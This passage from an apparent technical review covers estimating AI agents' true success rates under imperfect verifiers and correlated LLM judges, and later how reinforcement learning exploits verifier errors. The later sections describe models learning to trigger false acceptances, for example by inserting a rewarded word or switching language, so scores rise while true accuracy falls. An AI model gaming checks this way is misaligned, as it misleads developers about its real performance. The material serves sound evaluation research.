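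Bayesian versions of the method add outside information, such as expert opinion or earlier estimates of the error rates, in the form of a prior. Researchers can then fit models with more unknowns than the data alone could support, but when several explanations fit the data equally well, the result depends on the prior. A prior taken from the old agent's work would carry the same risk as reusing error rates from that work.

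Labelling some of the work is a better remedy. According to the NIH summary, a follow-up study by Albert and Dodd found that having gold-standard results for a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Without any labels, a developer can still fit several plausible models and report how much θ varies. In the third row, that would give a range of at least 0.40 to 0.47, which is too wide to show whether training helped.

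### How much a panel of AI judges adds

Medical tests often have different physical mechanisms. AI judges are mostly language models trained on similar text, so independence is harder to defend, and in 2026 several studies measured how far they depart from it. A common summary is the number of effective votes,

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, both used it.

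| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, text inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, comparing answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. In the main experiment, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges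 of the same accuracy. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But such disagreement can't explain all of them, since the panel had even fewer effective votes when comparing answers, a task whose labels were fixed in advance.

Dawid and Skene's method did not help much. It was right on 70.7% of the inference items, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Its best result on four datasets closed about a tenth of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. One would expect this if the judges' agreement makes the method misestimate their accuracy.

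Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The three most accurate judges they tested were right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

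Frontier judges and small open models shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07, the closest to independence of any of these results. But a latent class analysis needs at least three verifiers that are all independent of one another, and the small models' errors had a correlation of about 0.20 among themselves. The small models also picked the right answer from a pair only about two-thirds of the time, so their verdicts carried little information.

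Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling a model several times. On an adversarial set of comparisons, errors in samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. A single vote from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and a jury of five was right 48.2% of the time. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' accuracy by a median of 8 points on this set and 9 on another. Allowing for the measured correlation cut both medians to below one point, so dependence explains nearly all of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy.

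### Modelling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tried to use the dependence between judges with an Ising model, which has one term for each judge's tendency to say yes and one for each pair's tendency to agree. In the fullest version of the model, these terms differ depending on whether the right answer is yes or no, so an unusual degree of agreement can be evidence about which answer is right.

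They tested it with six judges on three tasks. The last two columns are majority votes, which assume independence.

| Task | Full Ising model | Ising model, same pair terms in both classes | Weighted vote | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the loss from ignoring dependence between judges doesn't necessarily shrink as the panel grows. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but on a fixed share of items most of the panel gives the wrong answer. A vote that assumes independence counts this agreement as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer, while a rule that uses the pattern of dependence makes almost no errors when the panel is large.

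These results are more encouraging than Kohli's, but they concern labelling individual items, and a method can label items better without estimating θ accurately. The full model also has many unknowns. With six judges, it has 43 to estimate from 63 independent frequencies. With three judges, it has 13 unknowns and only seven frequencies, so it could not be fitted without further assumptions or labels.

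In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) checked estimates of θ and of the error rates for repeated verdicts from one judge. They asked seven open models to decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, using 250 items from the two parts of the VerifyBench benchmark. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. On the part with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

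On these data, the standard latent class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part. The latent class model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 points.

Zhang and Martinez's alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around the judge's sensitivity for correct items and around the judge's false acceptance rate for incorrect ones. One extra number, the correlation between repeated verdicts, describes how much they vary. With this model, the intervals for θ and the false acceptance rate contained the true value about 90% of the time on the balanced part of the benchmark.

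However, the average interval for the false acceptance rate was 53 points wide, about 12 times as wide as under the standard model. In simulations with a simpler fitting method, the new model still underestimated the judge's errors when verdicts were highly correlated. With ten verdicts and a correlation of 0.75, its 95% intervals for the sum of the error rates contained the true value only 56% of the time. Most of the models had a correlation of 0.7 or more when given the benchmark's standard prompt.

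The average error in θ also depended on the quality of the judge. It was about 3 points when J was above 0.8 and 34 points when J was below 0.2. Revealing the true labels of a tenth of the items reduced the average error from 12 points to 3 among judges with a positive J. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items so that the proportion correct nearly matched that of the whole sample, which a developer who does not already know θ cannot do.

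### Bounds without independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if a panel's errors may be related in any way at all, its verdicts alone cannot narrow the range of θ, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Whatever pattern of verdicts a developer observes, correct and incorrect attempts might produce it equally often, and the verdicts would then provide no information about which attempts are correct. Assuming that correct work receives at least as many acceptances as incorrect work does not help, because that still allows both to receive the same number.

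Outside evidence about accuracy does help. If a verifier's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a.

The upper limit holds because the verifier accepts at least a fraction a of the correct attempts. The lower limit assumes that every correct attempt passes, along with as many incorrect ones as b allows.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 comments, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, so θ had to lie between 0.50 and 0.71. Two weaker models gave wider ranges that contained this one. Without an assumption about dependence, using the full pattern of agreement among the three models did not narrow it. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widened the range to between 0.47 and 0.74.

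The bounds leave a wide range of possible gains. Suppose that in Case A the developer is sure only that the verifier's sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.70 for both agents. Then θ is between 0.26 and 0.56 before training and between 0.41 and 0.69 after, so the gain could be anything from −16 to +43 points.

Comparing several verifiers can still expose a false assumption, because each gives its own range for θ, and θ must lie in all of them. Suppose that after training one verifier accepts 80% of attempts and another accepts 48%. Under the limits above, θ must be at least 0.71 according to the first and at most 0.56 according to the second. No value of θ satisfies both, so, sampling error aside, at least one verifier must be less accurate on the new agent's work than the developer assumed. To run this check, the developer has to store each verifier's verdicts separately.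 In the toxicity example, storing only the number of judges that flagged each comment widened the range from 0.50–0.71 to 0.35–0.73.

### Testing whether a panel is independent enough

A developer with four verifiers can check for related errors without labels by estimating θ from each of the four possible trios. Large differences between the estimates would show that some of the verifiers' errors are related. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the errors are unrelated, because if all four verifiers accept the same convincing wrong answers, every trio gives the same wrong estimate.

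A decisive test requires a sample of attempts graded against a better standard. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation between verdicts separately for correct and incorrect items, since shared false acceptances and shared false rejections are different problems. The developer should also count how often the whole panel is wrong at once. In the running example, three verifiers with independent errors would all accept 0.2³, or 0.8%, of incorrect attempts. In the third row of the earlier table, they all accept about 13%. A sample of 100 incorrect attempts would therefore contain about one such case if the errors were independent and 13 if they were shared as in that row, a difference that is easy to detect.

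Smaller departures from independence take more labels to detect. If the verifiers all accepted the same 3.5% of wrong answers, θ would be biased by 2 points, and the panel would unanimously accept about four in every 100 incorrect attempts. Distinguishing that from independence with reasonable confidence would take around 300 incorrect attempts. How much dependence a developer can tolerate depends on the size of the gain. A bias of 2 points matters little if the estimated gain is 15 points, but it could account for most of a gain of 3.

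A low average correlation between judges does not guarantee that a panel is reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a few vulnerable judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. They recommend using trusted examples to identify which judges fail together.

The developer would also have to repeat the test on the new agent's work. In the third row of the table, the verifiers' mistakes were independent before training and became related only because the new agent produced answers that all three accepted.

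## Regrading a random sample by a better standard

Error-rate correction and latent class analysis both depend on assumptions about how verifiers err, and training can break those assumptions. A developer can avoid these assumptions by regrading a random sample of each agent's attempts by a better standard. The developer can then estimate how far the verifier's score is off for each agent, whatever the reason, and calculate how much sampling error the estimate is likely to have.

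### Patients who never had a biopsy

The method has roots in medical studies where only some patients had the definitive test. Begg and Greenes warned in 1983 that leaving out the other patients can seriously bias estimates of the accuracy of the test being evaluated, and that any adjustment requires assumptions about how doctors chose which patients to verify.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer (the verifier) and some then have a biopsy (the better standard). Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, 48% have cancer, and the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity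 of 58%.

For each scan result, Begg and Greenes's method takes the share of biopsied people who have cancer and applies it to everyone with that result. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives 67 cancers, and an eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. Estimated prevalence falls from 48% to 23%, sensitivity falls to 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

This calculation assumes that people who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than others with the same scan result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the assumption fails if doctors also used other information about the patient to decide whom to biopsy. It holds by design if researchers choose people for biopsy at random among those with the same scan result.

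Alonzo and Pepe applied random selection to the 294 chlamydia specimens that discrepant resolution would never have rechecked. Two of these were positive on PCR. A laboratory could run PCR on a random half and count each infection it found as two. On average this gives the right total, but with only two infections, the half might contain none, one or both. The immunoassay's estimated detection rate would be 0.889, 0.828 or 0.774 respectively. In general, Alonzo and Pepe weight each retested specimen by the inverse of the fraction sampled. They calculate that testing half of these specimens makes the standard error of the detection rate 15% larger than testing all of them.

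### Correcting the score with a random sample

For an agent, the simplest version is the difference estimator:

estimated θ = (share of all attempts the verifier accepts) + (average of truth minus verdict in the regraded sample).

Truth and verdict are each 1 or 0, so a wrongful rejection counts as +1 in the second term, a wrongful acceptance as −1, and a correct verdict as 0. In the running example, the verifier wrongly rejects 4% of attempts and wrongly accepts 12% before training, so the correction averages −8 points.

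| | Verifier's score | Average correction | Estimated θ | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.480 | −0.080 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Case A | 0.585 | −0.035 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Case B | 0.540 | −0.140 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In Case B, the new agent's wrong answers are more convincing, and wrongful acceptances rise from 12% of attempts to 18%. About 18% of the new sample will therefore be wrongful acceptances, so the correction grows by about six points and cancels the false gain. This works even if the developer doesn't know that the false acceptance rate changed.

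Using the verdicts also makes the estimate more precise than the labels alone would. If the developer regrades 200 attempts and ignores the verifier, the standard error before training is √(0.40 × 0.60/200), or 3.5 points. The difference between truth and verdict varies less than the truth does, because it is zero for 84% of attempts. Its average over the 200 attempts has a standard error of 2.8 points, and so does the estimate if the verifier has scored a very large number of attempts.

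### Tuning the estimate

Machine-learning researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference, after work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. Chaganty and colleagues suggested an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for correcting automatic scores of language systems. The basic form is the difference estimator, which counts each "accept" verdict as one full success, and that is too much when the verifier makes mistakes. In the running example, 75% of accepted attempts and 8% of rejected ones are correct, so accepted attempts are only 67 percentage points more likely to be correct.

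The tuned version multiplies the verdicts by a number λ:

estimated θ = (share correct in the sample) + λ × (share accepted among all attempts − share accepted in the sample).

Suppose the verifier accepts 48% of all attempts but 52% of those in the sample. The sample probably contains too many successes, so the developer lowers the estimate by λ times the 4-point gap, which is 2.7 points when λ = 0.67. Setting λ to 0 ignores the verifier, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. The best λ is the covariance of truth and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict, which equals the 67-point difference above.

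The following table compares standard errors, in points, for one agent with 200 regraded attempts and a very large number of verdicts. For error-rate correction, the developer measures sensitivity and specificity on the same 200 attempts.

| Method | Before training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Difference estimator | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
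| Tuned estimator | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Error-rate correction does worst because it uses the sample only to learn how often the verifier errs, and ignores the share of the sample that was correct, which is also an estimate of θ. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* imply that, in large samples, the tuned estimator is equivalent to averaging that share with the error-rate-corrected estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. The paper proves that no estimator of the usual kind can have a smaller variance than the tuned one when truth and verdict are both yes or no. It also proves that even the untuned version beats error-rate correction unless the verifier is perfect. Error-rate correction still has the one advantage that a developer can reuse old labels if the error rates stay fixed, a case this comparison doesn't cover because it assumes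 a random sample of the agent's own work.

The difference is largest for weak verifiers. In the paper's simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, intervals from error-rate correction were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned estimator. The paper also used people's votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models. It treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the other comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with the difference estimator and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. However, the 41 to 49 votes in each sample would alone have given an interval at most about 26 points wide, so these judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

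### Augmented weighting

Augmented inverse-probability weighting extends the method in two ways. The developer can regrade some kinds of attempt more often than others, and can use more information than the verdict. It has four steps:

1. Predict the probability m that each attempt is correct, using the verdict and anything else on record, such as the attempt's length.
2. Give each attempt a known probability φ of being regraded, and draw the sample.
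3. Score each attempt as m. If it was regraded, add (truth − m)/φ.
4. Average the scores of all the attempts.

Suppose five accepted attempts are all wrong, but the prediction for each is 0.75. The developer regrades one of the five. The other four score 0.75 each and the regraded one scores 0.75 − 0.75/0.20 = −3, so the five add up to zero, the true number of correct attempts. Dividing by φ, here 0.20, makes each regraded attempt stand for the similar ones that nobody regraded.

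The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the prediction for an attempt does not use that attempt's own label. Developers usually ensure this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part from the others. They can also safely use old labels to make the predictions. In Case B, predictions based on the old agent's work would be too high for accepted attempts, but the estimate would still average 0.40 and its standard error would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

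Medical statisticians had made a similar recommendation for studies that screen everyone with a cheap test and examine only some people closely. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) compared filling in the missing diagnoses, reweighting the known ones, and a "semiparametric efficient" method from the same family as augmented weighting. It favored the last because that method was more robust than the others and about as precise.

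### A simulation with four agents

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) compared the main approaches on a partly simulated benchmark, running the simulation 250 times. Four agents produced different kinds of attempt, and the judge's error rates depended on the kind of attempt but not on which agent made it. For the method that reuses error rates, Ameur and colleagues supplied the exact average rates for the calibration sample, so its errors came only from applying those rates to other agents.

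| Method | Average error (points) | Largest bias (points) | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused error rates | 16.8 | 24.5 | 1.6% |
| Exact error rates for each kind of attempt | 1.8 | – | 93.9% |
| Random regrading, equal probabilities | 2.3 | under 0.3 | 93.9% |
| Random regrading, uncertain attempts oversampled | 2.1 | under 0.3 | 95.0% |

Reusing the error rates never put the four agents in the right order, while both versions of random regrading usually did. Using the exact error rates for each kind of attempt worked about as well as regrading, but no developer knows those rates.

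A developer could estimate the error rates for each kind of attempt, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, task family and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the kinds that had at least five correct and five incorrect examples covered only 21% of the new agent's attempts, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the error was still 7.7 points. Regrading a random 12% of the new agent's attempts kept the error at about 2 points. The paper does not give the total number of attempts, so the number of labels this saved is unknown.

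Ameur and colleagues also tested a panel of three judges that used no labels. When the judges' errors were independent, the panel's average error was 0.85 points, about the same as that of a random 10% regrade (0.6 to 1.0). As the judges' errors became more related, the panel's error rose to 3.4 points, while the regrade's stayed in the same range. They therefore recommend regrading as the default when there is a budget for it, with the panel as a secondary check.

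These results support the mathematics, but the size of the bias depends on how the simulated agents differ. Audits of successive versions of real agents are better evidence of its size. The simulations also treat the expert's label as the truth, and any error in the better standard would carry over into the estimate.

### Looking at the results too often

Regrading is slow, so developers tend to check the estimate as labels arrive and stop once the interval looks decisive. Each check adds another chance of stopping on an interval that misses the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 attempts and recalculated a standard 95% interval after every attempt. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

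A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid at every check, did so in 99.5%. It works like a set of bets in which, for each candidate value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets against that value as the labels come in. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The 95% interval contains the candidates whose gamblers still have less than 20.

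The developer may stop at any time, or use earlier results to change which attempts to regrade. But at the end of the audit, the interval was wider on average than a standard one. The guarantee also requires a fixed agent and independently drawn tasks, so the developer can't update the agent during the audit.

Tasks from the same software project are often not independent, which can make any of these intervals too narrow. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of runs. Treating each project as a unit lowered this to 3.5%.

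### How many labels a verifier can save

With unlimited verdicts, the tuned estimator makes each label worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. In the running example ρ² is 0.47 before training, so each label is worth 1.9, and 200 regraded attempts give the same precision as about 380 without the verifier. In Case B, ρ² falls to 0.35 and each label is worth 1.5. More verdicts cannot raise these figures, because the verifier's average error still has to be estimated from the labels.

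*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit if the developer samples uniformly at random and uses only a yes-or-no verdict. It also proves that if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than that of the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

A judge that is usually right does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose an agent is right on 950 of 1,000 tasks and a judge grades 950 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. Because only half of the rejected answers are wrong, each label gives only as much precision as 1.9 labels would without the judge. A judge that accepts everything also grades 950 answers correctly, but it saves no labels.

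A factor of two is also where error-rate correction does exactly as well as the labels alone. When half the attempts are correct and sensitivity equals specificity, ρ equals J, so the factor reaches two at Lee and colleagues' threshold of about 0.71.

Dorner and colleagues estimated how much a judge could at most reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where judges compare two models' replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction could exceed half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With the judge's stated probabilities instead, it could slightly exceed half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but was still less than half for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge.

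In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked when error-rate correction needs fewer human labels than direct grading. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Correction saved labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but correction needed four times as many labels as direct grading. These figures assume the best mix of correct and incorrect calibration examples and leave out the effort of finding them. The tuned estimator never does worse than direct grading in large samples, but with Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, each label would have been worth at most 1.25 labels in direct grading.

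The limit of two does not apply when checking work is much easier than doing it, as it may be with a good test suite. If half the attempts are correct, a verifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 makes each label worth about five labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, so halving the judge's mistakes doubles the limit. Medical researchers had similar doubts about cheap first tests. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) states that two-phase designs are "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds", though they can help to find patients who need treatment.

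Measuring a gain takes more labels than measuring one score, because both agents contribute error. In Case B, with 1,000 attempts per agent and 200 of each regraded, the tuned estimate of the gain is zero with a 95% margin of 7.9 points. Using the labels alone would give 9.6 points, and calibrating each agent separately gave 14. Even with unlimited verdicts, the developer would have to regrade about 1,200 attempts per agent to reduce the margin to 3 points. Every new version also needs its own sample.

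### Choosing which attempts to regrade

Labels are most useful where the outcome is hardest to predict. For a fixed number of labels, the best probability of regrading an attempt is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance that the attempt is correct. In the running example, this square root is 0.43 for accepted attempts and 0.27 for rejected ones. A developer with 200 labels for 1,000 attempts should therefore regrade about 120 of the 480 accepted attempts and 80 of the 520 rejected ones.

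This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 2.52 to 2.45 points with unlimited verdicts. In practice the developer also has to learn m from a pilot sample, which reduces the gain. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, equal probabilities gave a variance 7.7% above the best possible. With probabilities learned from a pilot, the variance was 7.6% above the best possible with 20,000 attempts and 1.8% above it with 500,000. Equal probabilities are a sensible default for most developers.

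Allocating the sample badly across groups can make the estimate less accurate than not grouping at all. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 at random. Taking the same number from each band gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because some bands contained few answers. Sampling each band in proportion to its size gave 2.5 points, slightly below the 2.8 expected without bands. The model's confidence only determined the groups, so it did not have to be accurate.

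Oversampling helps much more when one verdict is nearly always right. Suppose an answer matcher scores 1,000 attempts, 800 of them correct, and accepts 720 correct answers and no wrong ones. Regrading 200 attempts, with accepted and rejected attempts sampled at the same rate, estimates the share correct with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Regrading 5% of the accepted attempts (36) and using the other 164 labels on rejected ones reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

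If the developer also left out the 36 accepted attempts, they would be assuming that accepted work is correct. Suppose training taught the agent to fool the matcher on a tenth of its accepted answers. The 36 regraded attempts would then contain three or four wrong ones on average, and the estimate would fall accordingly. If accepted attempts had no chance of being regraded, the developer would find none of these errors. Discrepant resolution has this flaw when only rejected work is rechecked.

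If the developer cannot check some kind of attempt, they can justify only a range for the success rate. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, a fifth of an agent's attempts were of a kind for which nobody could determine the judge's error rates, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.445 to 0.645. It was 0.525. Extrapolating from the agent's short attempts gave 0.431, which is below the range.

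Very small regrading probabilities cause a different problem, because each regraded attempt stands for many others. With a 5% chance of regrading, one unexpected failure among 1,000 attempts lowers the estimate by about 2 points. With a 1% chance, it lowers the estimate by about 10. In Cronin and Vickers' scan example, each biopsied person with a normal scan stood for ten people, so finding one cancer among them instead of two would raise the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test whose corrected sensitivity of 100% would have fallen to 70% with one missed case.

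A reasonable plan for 200 labels is to label about 50 attempts drawn with equal probabilities as a pilot, then use the results to set the sampling probabilities for the rest, with a minimum of perhaps 5%. The developer has to record each attempt's probability before seeing its label, and predictions for the pilot attempts should use only pilot labels. Failures that users report can improve the predictions but should not be used in the correction itself, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be reported.

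## Does training against a verifier change its error rates?

Methods that avoid regrading every new agent's work usually assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same. Training an agent on the verifier's verdicts gives a specific reason to doubt this assumption.

### Why false acceptances can grow

Reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more common. In the running example, 36% of the untrained agent's attempts are correct and accepted, 12% are wrong and accepted, 4% are correct and rejected, and 48% are wrong and rejected. Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same kind of attempt, as a test suite does, and training triples the odds of acceptance. The true success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The false acceptance rate also rises, from 0.20 to 0.43, because more of the agent's remaining mistakes are of the kind the verifier accepts. The score rises from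 0.48 to 0.73, a gain of about 25 points when the true gain is 17.

If the verifier erred at random, it could accept a wrong attempt once and reject the same attempt the next time. All kinds of mistake would earn the same reward on average, so training could not favour the kinds the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate would stay at 0.20. The same true gain of 17 points would then be measured as 12 points, the usual shrinkage.

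*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the task or other features of the response, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

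The tripling example assumes that correct and wrong accepted attempts grow at the same rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), work out when the wrong ones grow faster. Let g be the average direction in which a model's parameters must move to make correct attempts more likely, h the same for wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and r the same for rejected attempts. If the verifier accepts all correct work, the wrong share q of accepted attempts grows when

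(h − g)·(g − r) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that turn rejected work into correct work favour accepted mistakes even more, as a more assured style of writing might. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted mistakes tend to reinforce themselves once they are common. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when half were.

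### Random errors mostly slow training down

*Rate or Fate?* models training with a verifier whose errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. If w is the share of attempts at a task that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. With 60% of attempts wrong and the running example's verifier, J/σ is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier, so training starts at about 69% of full speed. As long as J stays above zero, w still heads towards zero. The last mistakes disappear slowly, however. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

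Experiments with artificial noise partly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's score on the true tests late in training was within one point of that of a model trained without noise, though the interval allowed a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the results of individual attempts or tests did more damage and lowered the score by 3 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that random noise reduced two small models' accuracy on school mathematics and that more computation did not close the gap. This contradicts the prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning.

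Training can succeed with a noisy verifier without making that verifier's scores accurate. Plesner and colleagues could see that their model had learned well because they evaluated it with the true tests, on which its score rose from about 0.49 to 0.89, a gain of 40 points. The noisy verifier, which inverted a fifth of results, would have shown a rise from about 0.49 to 0.73, or 24 points.

Their noise also changed each time the model attempted a problem, so it could not represent a verifier that consistently makes the same mistakes. They came closer by replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's score kept rising while the score on the true tests peaked at 0.70 and fell to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score on the true tests was 0.87. These are single runs, and the judge scored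 training problems while the true tests covered other problems. Even the model trained with the smaller judge improved from 0.49 to 0.65 on the true tests, so training can still help when the judge's score is misleading.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker for long sums with decimals. Two small models trained with the perfect checker improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement, but false acceptances that the models could learn to trigger did lasting harm.

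One faulty checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one. It was informative at the start, but its false acceptance rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500, which brought its J close to zero. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and its true accuracy levelled off.

Other checkers accepted any response that contained a chosen word. The outcome depended on what else the model did when it used that word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was a harmless opening, and 0.6% when it belonged to a style of response that replaced the calculation. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a pattern's "conditional advantage", or how much better or worse than average responses containing the pattern are by the true standard. Rewarding a pattern that had a negative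 conditional advantage led to collapse if the pattern was common, but rare patterns of this kind tended to die out.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict final accuracy. Halving the range of accepted wrong answers, so that they all lay on one side of the truth, lowered the initial false acceptance rate but also reduced final accuracy. The model could now learn to err consistently in that direction. A developer who measures error rates only on the untrained agent could therefore choose the more damaging of two verifiers.

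When a checker makes systematic errors, training can also change its sensitivity. In one test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. One model soon learned to answer in Chinese, and the checker then accepted its correct answers. Someone looking only at the score would have mistaken part of the resulting increase for better arithmetic.

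Using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely fixed the models whose accuracy had levelled off. Those whose accuracy had collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases, though, the faulty checker's false acceptance rate still rose to 1, because the models learned to include the trigger alongside correct work. The resulting models were good at arithmetic, but the faulty checker would have given them the same score if they had been bad at it.

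### Training with an exact verifier alongside

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task where a program could compute the true score of every attempt. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten facts, such as the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the facts that determined it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program could work out exactly which facts mattered. The true score is at most 1 and falls when the model omits relevant facts or adds irrelevant ones.

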